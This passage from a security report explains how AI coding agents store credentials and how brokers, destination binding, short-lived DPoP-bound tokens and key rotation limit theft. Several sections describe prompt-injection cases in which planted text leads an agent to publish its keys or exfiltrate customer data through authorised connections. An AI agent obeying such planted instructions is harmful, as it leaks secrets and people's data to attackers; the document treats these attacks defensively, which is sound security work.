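Even where planted text can't reveal the key, it can lead the agent to use it, whichever arrangement the developer chooses.

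Moving a key out of configuration files is worthwhile even if the developer does nothing else, because it protects the key from anyone who only downloads published files and from infostealers that only copy a set list of files. Malware that requests the key from the credential store is harder to stop.

### What current agents do by default

The next table shows where each agent stores its own login credentials by default, based on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* and GitHub's instructions for Copilot CLI.

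| Agent | macOS | Windows | Linux |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | Keychain | File in the user's profile | File that only the user can read |
| Codex | Plaintext file | Plaintext file | Plaintext file |
| Copilot CLI | Keychain | Credential Manager | Desktop keyring, if there is one |

Two of these agents may save the login in a file even where the table shows a credential store. If Claude Code cannot save the login to Keychain, for example because Keychain is locked during a remote session, it writes the login to a file instead. Copilot CLI asks the user before falling back to a file.

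Codex users can choose the operating system's store, or an automatic mode that uses the store if it is available. OpenAI's *Authentication* warns users who keep the file to treat it like a password. Codex uses the automatic mode for logins to MCP servers, so by default it may protect those logins better than its own. OpenAI still listed the same defaults in September 2026.

Other agents commonly store credentials in plaintext. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) reviewed 14 AI tools in May and found that many kept credentials as plaintext in predictable places. Signing in through a browser instead of pasting a key doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent has to save the resulting token. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* shows that on Linux, Claude Code's credentials file also contains the tokens for MCP servers that the user has signed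 in to.

A credential in an environment variable can also override a well-protected login. GitHub warns that a token set this way silently overrides the one in the keychain, so a developer who set a powerful GitHub token for another program may be giving it to Copilot. Claude Code also uses an API key from the environment instead of a saved subscription login. It asks for approval the first time, but not when it runs non-interactively.

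These defaults don't apply to a key that the developer typed into an MCP declaration. That key stays in the declaration until somebody moves it.

### Why encryption may not stop an infostealer

Encryption protects a stored secret from someone who has the disk but not the user's session, such as the thief of a switched-off laptop. An infostealer runs inside the session, so if the store gives the decrypted secret to any program running as the user, the infostealer can request it just as the agent does. Rubín also warns about applications that encrypt their data but keep the decryption key beside it.

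In *Skipping the Lock*, the identity security company Silverfort reports that any program running as the user could read Claude Code's macOS Keychain entry without a password or fingerprint. The entry also included credentials for connected MCP servers, and an attacker could use the stolen credentials from another machine. By contrast, macOS asks the user to confirm when another program requests the credential of Anthropic's Claude Desktop app.

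Silverfort calls this a design flaw rather than a vulnerability because the attacker must already be running code as the user. Anthropic closed the 25 June report as "informative" within 19 minutes, according to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS*, and the flaw has no CVE identifier. The two companies disagree about whether an agent should protect its secrets from the user's other programs.

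Expert Insights thinks Silverfort's case is strongest for malware that runs once and takes what it can, because a Keychain prompt would stop it. That seems right, and Claude Desktop shows that the prompt is practical for at least one of Anthropic's products. The prompt would help less against malware that stays on the machine, which could wait until the user expects a prompt and approves it without thinking.

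A store can also check which program is making a request. For requests from Claude, 1Password verifies the application's code signature, which identifies its developer, and rejects requests from anything else. The user then confirms which account Claude may ask about, and each agent session gets its own credentials. An infostealer can't easily pass the signature check, but an agent following planted instructions can, because it is the approved program.

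### One request through a broker

To use a broker, Wren's developer registers a connection called "tickets". The record contains the ticket service's address, the key, and where to put the key in a request. The developer then asks Wren to summarise a complaint.

1. The model asks to read ticket 4812 through the connection "tickets". Neither the model nor Wren has the key.
2. Wren passes the request to the broker, a separate program whose memory and files Wren can't read.
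3. The broker checks that this session may use the connection, and that the request is going to the registered address.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The ticket service accepts the key and replies, and the broker passes the reply to Wren.

If an attacker now plants an instruction to publish Wren's ticket key, Wren has no key to publish. A broker could therefore have prevented the "Comment and Control" leaks, in which agents posted their own keys on GitHub.

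*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker of this kind for agents in healthcare. Each agent runs in a container, and a second container holds the keys for Anthropic, GitHub and other services. The agent sends its requests to an address on the same machine, where the second container adds the right key and forwards them. The second container also limits the frequency, destination and size of requests. An audit of the agents had found keys scattered across shell startup files, workspace files, and configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

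Other brokers restrict the agent to particular actions. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a local broker that gives the agent permission to make web requests in a fixed format and carries out remote logins for it. Each permission is tied to one session, so a copied permission is meant to be useless in another session. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it, so the design still lacks evidence from real attacks.

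A broker or gateway must also keep secrets out of its replies. OpenClaw's gateway was supposed to hide secrets from programs that could read its configuration, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-43528* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.4.14 returned them in full under two alternative field names. An attacker with only this read access could collect the keys for model providers and messaging channels.

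### Tying a secret to its destination

A broker has to control where each secret goes. If Wren could choose the address, planted text could make it name an attacker's server, and the broker would send the key there. Claude Code had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-21852, though it didn't involve a broker. According to NVD, a project's settings file could change the server address and expose the user's API key.

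The remedy is destination binding, which records the permitted address with each secret and refuses to send the secret anywhere else. Ganesan compares this to passkeys. With a passkey, the browser determines which site is asking, so a convincing fake of a bank's page doesn't get a login that works at the bank. An agent can also be deceived, so Ganesan argues that trusted software should choose the destination for it.

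A program can bind secrets to destinations without a full broker. Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage* explains how gcx, a command-line tool for Grafana's monitoring service, keeps each secret in the operating system's store and only a reference to it in the configuration file. gcx ties the reference to the file's location and the credential's destination. The reference therefore doesn't work in a copy of the file, and changing the destination address in the original should invalidate it too. But gcx still receives the secret, so this doesn't protect against malware that can read the secret from the store.

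Redirects can get around a careless check. If a permitted service redirects a request to another address, a broker that follows the redirect with the key attached will send the key there. Kenney and colleagues advise blocking this, although their own tests of a broker did not cover it.

### Sixteen probes of Corvic's vault

Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested their own company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the isolated environment where the platform runs agents' code. In each, they gave the code a single connection, to FRED (an economic data service) in the first and GitHub in the second. They then searched for the credential from inside the environment, as an attacker in control of the agent would.

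They set an expected result for every probe in advance. An authenticated request to GitHub had to succeed. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, had to return no credential. OpenAI's API, which was unrelated to either connection, had to return an error for missing login details. The GitHub request served as a control, because an environment with no network access would also have leaked nothing.

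All 16 probes, in seven control domains, had the expected security outcome. Five tested whether the vault attached a credential only for the right host. There were two probes each for environment variables, files, disclosure to other sites, what the code could read of the credential, and the addresses where cloud machines can obtain their own credentials. The last tested whether an authorised request worked. The request to GitHub succeeded although the code supplied no credential, and the researchers found none in the environment's 20 variables or the 12 file locations they checked.

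The FRED connection failed because the vault was wrongly set up to put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED replied that no key was set. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a fault in how the connection worked. However, the successful GitHub request counts among the 16 passes, while the failed FRED request doesn't count as a failure, so the perfect score covers security but not reliability. Unreliable connections can become a security problem if a frustrated developer pastes the key into the chat to get the work done.

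The experiments show that code can complete an authenticated request without being able to find the key in the obvious places. They are weak evidence of how well the product would withstand a determined attacker, because the researchers evaluated their own company's product, chose a small set of tests, and didn't repeat the trials. They did not test a malicious service at a permitted address or the theft of refresh tokens. They did not verify how the vault encrypts secrets or keeps each customer's secrets separate, which matters most if someone breaks into the vault.

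### What an injected agent can still do

A broker can check that Wren may use the ticket connection, but it can't determine whose instructions Wren is following. A complaint could contain planted instructions for Wren to collect other customers' addresses and post them in a reply. Both requests would go to the right service through a connection the developer had authorised. The GitHub MCP attack would also work through a broker, since the attacker never needed to see the token.

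A broker doesn't narrow what a key permits, either. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. The score for credentials leaking to another site fell from 20 to 4, and the score for planted instructions fell from 25 to 12. The score for connections with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The researchers estimated these scores rather than measuring them, but a vendor has little reason to understate what its product achieves, so the small improvement for broad permissions is believable.

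The developer can reduce this risk by giving Wren a key that can read tickets but not delete them. If the ticket service doesn't offer such a key, the broker can enforce the limit, because it sees every request. It could allow reads, refuse deletions, and hold public replies until a person approves them. Kenney and colleagues recommend fixed rules for each request's address, type and amount of data, and human approval for actions such as transferring money, publishing or deleting. An attack that needs only permitted requests would still succeed, and too many approval requests would lead to approval fatigue, where people approve requests without checking them carefully.

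Even so, a broker limits the damage, because an attacker without a copy of the key loses access when the developer closes the connection.

### Breaches of central stores

A broker that serves many people moves their secrets from their laptops to one place, where a single intruder may reach them all. In 2026 this happened to several companies that held their customers' credentials.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an optional hosted service, Console, that brokers model keys. A team saves its key there, and its members use the models without seeing it. On the night of 16 October, an intruder accessed an older system and may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Keys that developers had saved only in OpenCode's local apps were not affected.

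Several users reported charges for usage that wasn't theirs, from about €200 to $1,700, but OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied or used a key. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Says a Breach Hit 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) adds that the company has not explained how it stored the keys or how the intruder got in. Without those details, other companies can't tell whether their own brokers have the same weakness.

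Two weeks later, the hosting platform Northflank told customers to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. Customers had also reported unauthorised use of AI keys they kept there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). A hosting platform has to decrypt these values to run its customers' programs, so an intruder with enough access to the platform may be able to decrypt them too. Encryption has the same limit on a laptop, but a breach of a hosting platform affects many customers at once. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that two more companies disclosed attacks at about the same time.

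The Airbyte breach in November is the best documented. Airbyte copies data between its customers' systems and stores the credentials it needs to do so. Tricot (2026), Airbyte's chief executive, writes in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that the attacker got in because one of the company's MCP servers had insufficient security controls and a tool for building connections could reach its internal network. Tricot also writes that for about 20% of cloud customers, the company either confirmed that the attacker had read credentials or couldn't rule it out.

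The attacker first read credentials at 6:20 pm Pacific time on 16 November. Staff declared a security incident a little over four hours later, and Airbyte had shut down the whole service by 4:45 the next morning. On 25 November the attacker used access from the same incident to publish altered versions of Airbyte's software, which for a few hours could send more credentials to an outside server. The operator of a central store also supplies software, so an intruder can use that software to reach secrets that were never in the store.

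Storing sign-in tokens instead of API keys doesn't remove the danger. In June, attackers got into the systems that connect the market intelligence platform Klue to its customers' other services, and used that access to reach sales data in Salesforce. Security companies were among the victims (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*). In a breach that the hosting company Vercel disclosed in April, the damage depended on how customers had labelled their secrets. Trend Micro explains that Vercel encrypted stored environment variables only if they were marked as sensitive, so an intruder with internal access could read the rest.

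These cases suggest keeping each store small. Customers of Airbyte's hybrid product were unaffected because the part of it that handles their data runs on their own infrastructure, isolated from the cloud service. A company can likewise run its own broker and keep production credentials separate from those for testing. The cases don't show that central stores lose more secrets than laptops do, because nobody has compared the losses. Infostealers infect far more machines than there are hosted brokers, and a company that reports a breach attracts attention that thousands of separate infections don't.

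The operating system's credential store may be the better choice for a developer who works alone with a few low-value keys, because a hosted broker adds another company that attackers can break into. A broker is justified for agents that read untrusted text and have access to production systems, if the organisation can secure and monitor it.

The owner of a brokered key should also set limits with the service that issued it. The Hacker News points out that a budget in OpenCode's Console counts only requests that pass through Console, so it can't limit a thief's spending on requests sent directly to the model provider. A spending limit at the provider applies to both kinds of requests.

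## Replacing standing keys with short-lived and device-bound credentials

A credential broker keeps a key away from the agent, but the key still works for anyone who copies it from the broker. An organisation can make a copied key less useful by replacing standing keys, which work for months or years, with tokens that have tighter limits.

### Four limits on a credential

Suppose the ticket service can issue Wren a token instead of the API key. The service can limit what the token permits, how long it lasts and where it works, and can require whoever uses it to hold a particular private key. The table shows what a thief could do with a copy of the token under each limit alone.

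| Limit | Setting for Wren's token | What a thief can do with a copy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Permission | Read tickets | Read tickets, but not answer or delete them |
| Lifetime | Ten minutes | Everything the token permits, until it expires |
| Audience | The ticket service | Use the token there, but at no other service |
| Key binding | A key in the laptop's security chip | Nothing, without that key |

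Permission is the only one of the four that helps when the agent itself misuses the token, as in the GitHub MCP attack.

Short-lived credentials protect best against thieves who sort or sell what they steal, and much less against a fast worm such as Miasma. Most of the Anthropic session tokens in the logs Okta studied had expired by the time a criminal vendor released them.

The audience limit protects against a dishonest or hacked service that receives a token and tries it elsewhere. An ordinary API key already has a narrow audience because only its issuer accepts it. The limit matters when several services accept tokens from the same source. Without it, a malicious MCP server could reuse Wren's token at a colleague's database.

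### Exchanging proof of identity for a token

A short-lived token is practical only if the agent can get a new one without asking the developer each time. In OAuth token exchange, a program submits one token and receives another suited to a particular service.

Suppose the payments company's employees sign in to all their work applications through one identity provider, and the ticket service trusts that provider. Wren then gets its token as follows:

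1. The developer signs in to the identity provider, and Wren receives an identity token, a signed statement of who signed in.
2. Wren sends the identity token back to the provider and asks for access to the ticket service.
3. The provider checks the company's rules. If they allow this developer to use the ticket service through Wren, it returns a second signed statement, addressed to the ticket service.
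4. Wren presents that statement to the ticket service's authorization server, the part that issues tokens. The server checks the signature and returns an access token that can read tickets for ten minutes.
5. Wren sends the access token with its requests to the ticket service's MCP server. When the token expires, Wren repeats the exchange.

The Model Context Protocol developer reference page *CrossAppAccessProvider* describes the same sequence for companies that centrally manage access to MCP servers. The statement in step 3 is called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.

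The laptop no longer holds a key to the ticket service that works for months, and an administrator can cut off Wren's access to every connected service by changing a rule at the identity provider. Tokens issued through token exchange can also identify both the person and the program acting for them, so the ticket service can log that Wren read the ticket on the developer's behalf.

However, the exchange starts from the developer's login session. An infostealer that copies the session may be able to request new tokens, depending on what else the provider checks. Ganesan points out that an ID-JAG carries no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on.

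A program in the cloud can use workload identity instead of a login session. The platform that runs a job gives it a signed statement identifying it, for example as the release job of a certain repository. The job presents this statement to a cloud provider, which checks it against a rule the owner has set and returns a temporary credential. Nobody has to store a cloud key in the job's settings. Package registries use the same method for publishing. However, code running inside the job can also request the credential, as the attack on TanStack showed.

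### Signing every request with DPoP

Both methods normally end with a bearer token, which a thief can use until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an internet standard from 2023, ties the token to a private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define the steps:

1. Wren creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and can show the public key to anyone.
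2. When Wren asks for a token, it attaches a proof, a short message that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the new token to that public key.
4. Wren signs a fresh proof for every request it sends to the ticket service. The proof covers the request's address and method (such as reading or sending), the time, a unique identifier, and a hash of the token.
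5. The ticket service checks that the proof is recent, fits the request and the token, and comes from the key to which the token is tied.

A thief who finds the token in a log or a chat transcript can't complete step 4. Copying an old proof along with the token hardly helps, because the proof is valid for only one address and method, and only for a short time. The service can also store each proof's identifier and reject reused proofs.

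If Claude Code had used bound tokens, DPoP would also have limited the damage from CVE-2026-21852, a flaw that let a project redirect the program's requests. The hostile server would have received a token and a proof signed for its own address, and the real service would have refused that proof.

The protection depends on how the private key is stored. If Wren keeps the key in a file beside the token, an infostealer takes both. A key in a security chip can't leave the machine, so a copied token is useless elsewhere, but malware on the laptop may still be able to get signatures from the chip. According to Fett and colleagues, DPoP can't prevent the equivalent attack in a web browser, where hostile code uses the key without copying it.

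Such code could also use the key to sign proofs dated in the future and send them out with the token. A service can block this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the service recently issued. Even without that requirement, the stolen proofs work only with tokens that existed when the code made them, because each proof includes the token's hash.

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the content of a request, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect it. An attacker who controls an agent's proxy and certificate settings could therefore change what Wren sends without invalidating the proof.

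### What MCP requires

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional. A remote server that uses it should follow the specification's rules, which are based on OAuth 2.1. These rules cover the four limits unevenly, as the table shows. The table draws on Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Limit | Required | Recommended |
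| :- | :- | :- |
| Permission | – | Ask only for the permissions the task needs |
| Lifetime | Replace refresh tokens for programs that have no credentials of their own | Issue short-lived access tokens |
| Audience | The agent names the server it wants a token for, and the server rejects tokens meant for others | – |
| Key binding | – | – |

The audience rules are the strictest. An MCP server that calls another service must get a separate token for it and may not pass on the one it received from the agent. This prevents a token for one server from also giving access to every service that server calls.

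The specification doesn't include key binding. It has agents send bearer tokens, and DPoP isn't on its list of standards. Fett and colleagues argue that limiting a token's audience has proved too cumbersome for many organisations, and that tying the token to the sender's key is a simpler and more robust defence against reuse at another service. The two limits also protect against different attackers. An audience limit doesn't stop an infostealer operator who copies a ticket token from using it at the ticket service, because that service is the token's intended audience.

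Under the permission rules, a token can accumulate permissions over a long session. If Wren lacks a permission, the server can reply with the one it needs, and Wren should then request a new token with that permission and all those it requested before. This saves the developer repeated approvals, but by the end of a long day the token may permit much more than the current task requires.

These rules do not cover local MCP servers. Under the specification, a server that an agent starts on the same machine and communicates with directly, as Wren does with the database server, should take its credentials from the environment. The database password can therefore be as long-lived and as widely readable as before. The Model Context Protocol group that works on authorization lists credentials for local servers as a topic it still has to discuss.

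One official extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a program sign in as itself without a user, and another provides central control through an identity provider. The MCP documentation says that neither is active by default and that the agent must explicitly support them. A company whose MCP servers use one of these extensions therefore can't assume that its agents do too.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge the gaps in their August 2026 roadmap. They write that authorization still assumes "a person approving access in a browser", while more and more requests come from agents in the cloud. They plan to finalise DPoP for MCP and promote its use, and to standardise how agents identify themselves through workload identity, ID-JAG and token exchange.

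### The Agent Authenticator proposal

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) combines all four limits in one design. Ganesan compared five incidents, including the GitHub MCP attack, Comment and Control, and Shai-Hulud, and based the design on the four classes of failure found in them.

| Failure class | What goes wrong | Ganesan's remedy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ambient bearer secrets | Nearby programs can read the credential, and anyone can use it anywhere | Keys in secure hardware, with tokens bound to them |
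| In-agent controls | Text that misleads the agent can also disable its safeguards | A separate program that checks every request |
| Over-broad scope | The credential permits too much and lasts too long | Limits and an expiry date that a person signs |
| Missing attribution | A service can't tell the agent's actions from its user's | A signed record that links each action to a person |

The authenticator is a separate program that runs outside the agent's account or sandbox and creates a different key for each service in the computer's secure hardware. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which service a signature is for.

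Before Wren can use a key, the developer signs a mandate with a passkey. The mandate names the key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh approval, and its expiry date. If Wren may pass work to another agent, that agent's mandate must be narrower than Wren's.

Suppose the mandate lets Wren read tickets freely but requires approval to publish a package. To read a ticket, Wren asks the authenticator, which checks the mandate and signs. The ticket service verifies the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token bound to Wren's key.

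When Wren tries to publish version 2.1 of the invoicing library, the authenticator sends a description of the action to the developer's phone, and the developer approves it with the passkey. This second signature covers only that action, so Wren can't reuse it for version 2.2. The registry also checks a counter that must rise with each signature, and treats a repeated number as a sign that somebody has cloned the key.

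Services need different levels of assurance, so the authenticator reports how well the key is protected on a scale from 0 (a key in ordinary software) to 3 (a key in isolated hardware that also protects the agent's code). A developer's laptop would typically reach level 2. A registry could require at least level 2 for publishing without understanding each manufacturer's chip.

Ganesan expects the design to block Comment and Control, the Nx attack and Shai-Hulud, and to contain the other two incidents. These are judgments, not test results, and they assume that the services involved would accept the new credentials. The Nx script, for example, would still have found something to steal unless every service the developer used had stopped issuing ordinary keys.

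No full implementation exists, so there are no measurements of speed, cost or how people respond to the approval requests. Ganesan plans prototypes for Linux, macOS and a protected cloud environment, and a formal check of the protocol.

The design also doesn't try to stop attackers who have administrator control of the machine or who compromise the identity provider. The administrator exclusion matters on developers' laptops, where people often have administrator rights. Secure hardware stops an attacker from copying a key, but on most desktop systems it can't identify the program requesting a signature. The authenticator therefore uses a software check to sign only for programs it launched and their descendants, and an administrator can defeat that check. A malicious hook or test script might pass it without any special rights, because Wren would have started it.

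Like a broker, the authenticator can't stop misuse within the agent's permissions. If planted text prompts a request that the mandate allows, the authenticator signs it. The approval step helps only with actions that someone has listed, and Ganesan acknowledges that people may approve those without reading them.

### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage with agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published in February 2026, raises basic questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should be tied to specific hardware, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

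The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November 2026 the centre had released a summary of them but was still collecting comments and had not yet drafted a project description. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.

NIST has begun a series of posts on agent identity. In the first, published in August, NIST warned against returning to outdated practices in the rush to deploy agents. It observed that identity systems have had many of the same problems for decades, and that existing standards are the best foundation. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October.

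On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens in general from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for APIs. An organisation can apply this advice to agents' tokens without waiting for the agent project.

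The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the OAuth standards, is also adapting existing protocols for agents instead of inventing new ones. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices for using OAuth and workload identity with agents. The draft's six contributors include people from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, companies that would have to support the result.

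According to Ganesan, the same six people have written a document for the IETF's working group on workload identity. It treats an agent as a kind of workload and doesn't tie the agent's key to a device or to a person's passkey. This approach may suit agents in the cloud better than those on laptops, where people and agents share an account.

Even OAuth 2.1, the standard on which MCP's rules are based, is still a draft. The IETF's OAuth group set a target of December 2026 for submitting it for approval. Many companies already use the draft, but details may still change.

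### Older services and unattended agents

An agent can't impose these limits alone. The ticket service has to issue tokens that expire and check the proofs that accompany them. If the service accepts only a static key, the developer can still choose the narrowest permissions it offers and keep the key in a broker. Ganesan's design has a similar fallback. The authenticator gets an old-style token through a broker and never shows it to the model, although it is still a bearer token.

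This affects many agents, because few of the MCP servers in Skverer's 2025 study used OAuth. In 2026, the Model Context Protocol roadmap still described existing servers as relying on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

This approach is harder to use with unattended agents. Suppose the payments company wants Wren to sort new tickets at 3 a.m. every night. Nobody is there to sign in through a browser, so the company needs an alternative, and it has several imperfect ones.

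Wren could keep a refresh token from the developer's last login. That avoids the nightly sign-in but leaves a long-lived secret on the machine. Replacing the refresh token at each use limits how long a stolen copy works. Software on a laptop usually has no credentials of its own, and in that case DPoP also requires the authorization server to tie the refresh token to the private key.

Wren could instead sign in as itself through the MCP extension for programs without a user. Using a stored password to do so would only replace one standing key with another. The MCP guide to the extension therefore recommends short-lived signed statements, which prove that Wren has a private key without sending it. That key still needs a safe place on the machine.

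Workload identity is the best fit if the nightly job runs in the cloud or on a build system, because the platform can verify the job's identity and nobody has to store a key. But no human approves the job's access, so its permissions have to be narrow from the start. Workload identity also works poorly on laptops, as Ganesan notes.

Approval by phone doesn't solve the problem of overnight work either. If Wren needs permission to send a refund at three in the morning, the job stops until somebody wakes up. The company might then exempt refunds from approval, which would remove the protection from the action that needs it most. It would be safer to let Wren prepare the refunds overnight and have a person approve them in the morning.

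Long tasks create a similar conflict. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, says that agents may work across several systems for long periods and need more privileges along the way, whereas OAuth often assumes short interactions. A company can split such a task into stages, each with its own token, so that the agent doesn't have permission to deploy code while it is still reading bug reports.

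Cloud accounts and build jobs are the sensible place to start because short-lived credentials are already available for them, and cloud credentials made up most of the stolen secrets in Wiz's analysis. For developers' laptops, some services now offer credentials with narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes. Key binding would protect better against infostealers, but it works only where both the agent and the service support it, and MCP doesn't yet require that support.

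## Rotating and revoking agent secrets

Many services don't issue short-lived tokens yet, so agents still depend on long-lived keys that somebody has to replace, both on a schedule and after a theft. If the owner disables a key too early, every program that still uses it stops working. GitGuardian says teams leave leaked keys in place because they fear such outages.

### Replacing a key without an outage

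Suppose the payments company wants to replace Wren's key for the ticket service. Google Cloud publishes a routine for its own keys, and much the same steps work for any service that accepts two keys at a time:

1. List every user of the key. The developer's laptop has it, and so do a nightly sorting job and a colleague's monthly report.
2. Create a second key with the same permissions, or fewer. Both keys now work.
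3. Put the new key in all three places, and restart any program that reads its key only at launch.
4. Check the ticket service's log to confirm that requests arrive with the new key and that nothing still uses the old one.
5. Disable the old key, but don't delete it yet.
6. Watch for failures and for late attempts to use the old key, then delete it.

The first step is usually the hardest, because people copy keys without telling anyone. Kenney and colleagues recommend recording an owner, permissions, expiry date and rotation method for every connection. They also recommend practising revocation before an incident, which is a good way to find programs nobody listed.

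The log in step 4 can miss a program that runs rarely. If the company forgot the monthly report, it would notice nothing wrong until the report failed weeks later, so step 5 only disables the key. AWS points out that the owner can quickly switch the key back on if something breaks.

An attempt to use the old key after rotation comes either from a program that someone forgot to update or from someone with a stolen copy. The request's network address often shows which.

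If the service allows only one key, rotation will cause a short interruption, so the company should schedule it when usage is low. Google Cloud advises against using expiring keys to force rotation, because a key that expires before anyone replaces it causes an outage.

### Keys, access tokens and refresh tokens

The six steps apply to static keys. An agent normally renews its own access tokens, so the owner only has to act when someone steals one.

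| Secret | Routine replacement | After a theft |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Static key | The owner creates a second key and retires the first | Revoke the key |
| Access token | The agent obtains a new one automatically | Revoke it if the service allows this, and revoke the refresh token too |
| Refresh token | The service issues a new one when the agent uses it, or the user signs in again | End the session or disconnect the agent in the account's settings |

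Revoking only the access token achieves little if the thief also has the refresh token. Deleting the login file on the laptop doesn't help either, because the thief's copy still works. The user has to end the session at the service.

Some services check an access token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. They may accept a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

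A service that replaces the refresh token after each use can also detect some thefts. If the thief uses the token first, Wren will later present a token that the service has already replaced. The service can then cancel the whole login, and the developer has to sign in again.

### Keys that work after deletion

Revocation can take longer than the owner expects. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, a study for the security company Aikido, Leon (2026) measured the delay. In each of ten trials, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent several requests a second until every request had failed for some minutes.

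The deleted keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Success rates fell unevenly because deletions reach Google's servers at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. If the project has Google's Gemini models enabled, a thief could use this time to copy uploaded files and stored conversations.

Google's other credentials stopped working much sooner, after about a minute for the newer type of Gemini key and about five seconds for service account keys. But even a few seconds can matter. Leon cites earlier research in which a deleted AWS key worked for another four seconds, long enough to create new credentials.

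Google initially declined to fix the problem but reopened the report on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage during that time. After that, Google's usage graph is less helpful because it combines rejected requests from all of a project's deleted keys.

### What a 90-day schedule achieves

Google Cloud recommends replacing keys at least every 90 days, and Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* gives the same interval as an example.

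Suppose the company replaces a key every T days, and a thief copies it at a random moment. The time left until the next replacement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T days, so the thief has an average of T/2 days to use it. With a 90-day schedule, that is 45 days.

Now suppose the company detects each theft and revokes the key D days after it happens, where D is no greater than T. In a fraction D/T of cases, the scheduled replacement comes first, and the thief has D/2 days on average. In all other cases, the thief has D days. The overall average is:

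(D/T) × (D/2) + (1 − D/T) × D = D − D²/(2T)

For T = 90 and D = 10, one theft in nine falls in the last ten days of the cycle and gives the thief five days on average. The other eight give the thief ten days each. The average over all thefts is about 9.4 days, compared with 45 without detection.

| Key replaced every | Average without detection | Revoked after 10 days | Revoked after 1 day |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
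| 365 days | 182.5 days | 9.9 days | 1.0 day |
| 90 days | 45 days | 9.4 days | 1.0 day |
| 30 days | 15 days | 8.3 days | 1.0 day |

If a company rotates keys quarterly and reliably detects thefts within ten days, switching to monthly rotation shortens the average time a stolen key works by only about a day. Halving the detection time to five days shortens it by more than four and a half days. A company with quarterly rotation should therefore usually work on detection next.

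This changes if the company misses many thefts, because scheduled rotation mainly protects against thefts that nobody notices. If the company detects only half of all thefts, the average is about 27 days with a 90-day schedule and about 12 days with a 30-day schedule.

The calculation assumes that thefts are spread evenly over the cycle, that detection always takes the same time, and that a revoked key stops working immediately. It also assumes that the thief gets one key and can't get its replacement. That last assumption fails if malware is still on the machine, because the thief can copy each new key.

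A thief can also do most of the harm on the first day, so days of access don't measure damage. KPMG relays the case of a three-person development team in Mexico whose stolen Google Cloud key ran up more than $82,000 in charges within 48 hours, compared with their usual bill of $180 a month. Even daily rotation would have left the thief many hours to use the key, but a spending limit might have stopped most of the charges.

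### How long leaked keys last

Many owners never replace a leaked key. Of the working secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. The figure for secrets found in 2025 was 77%. If the two groups are otherwise similar, three more years lowered the share by only 13 percentage points, so owners who don't act in the first year seldom act later.

*Keys on Doormats* (2026) found a similar pattern on websites. It searched the code that sites send to visitors' browsers for keys to 14 services and found 1,748 working keys on 9,804 websites. Archived copies showed that these keys had been public for 12 months on average and five years at most.

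The 12-month average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts. The researchers started with keys that still worked when they looked, so a key revoked after a day was unlikely to be in the sample.

The researchers then notified the owners. Within 14 days, the number of keys exposed on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had removed the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone with a cached or archived copy could still use it. 660 keys still worked on day 172.

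Some owners left keys active because they thought the keys were harmless. One developer of radio transmitter firmware used by many drone and toy makers said that an exposed GitHub token could only read public code. The developer then checked, found that the token had full access, and revoked it. Owners should check a key's permissions on the service itself before deciding to leave it active.

### How quickly thieves try them

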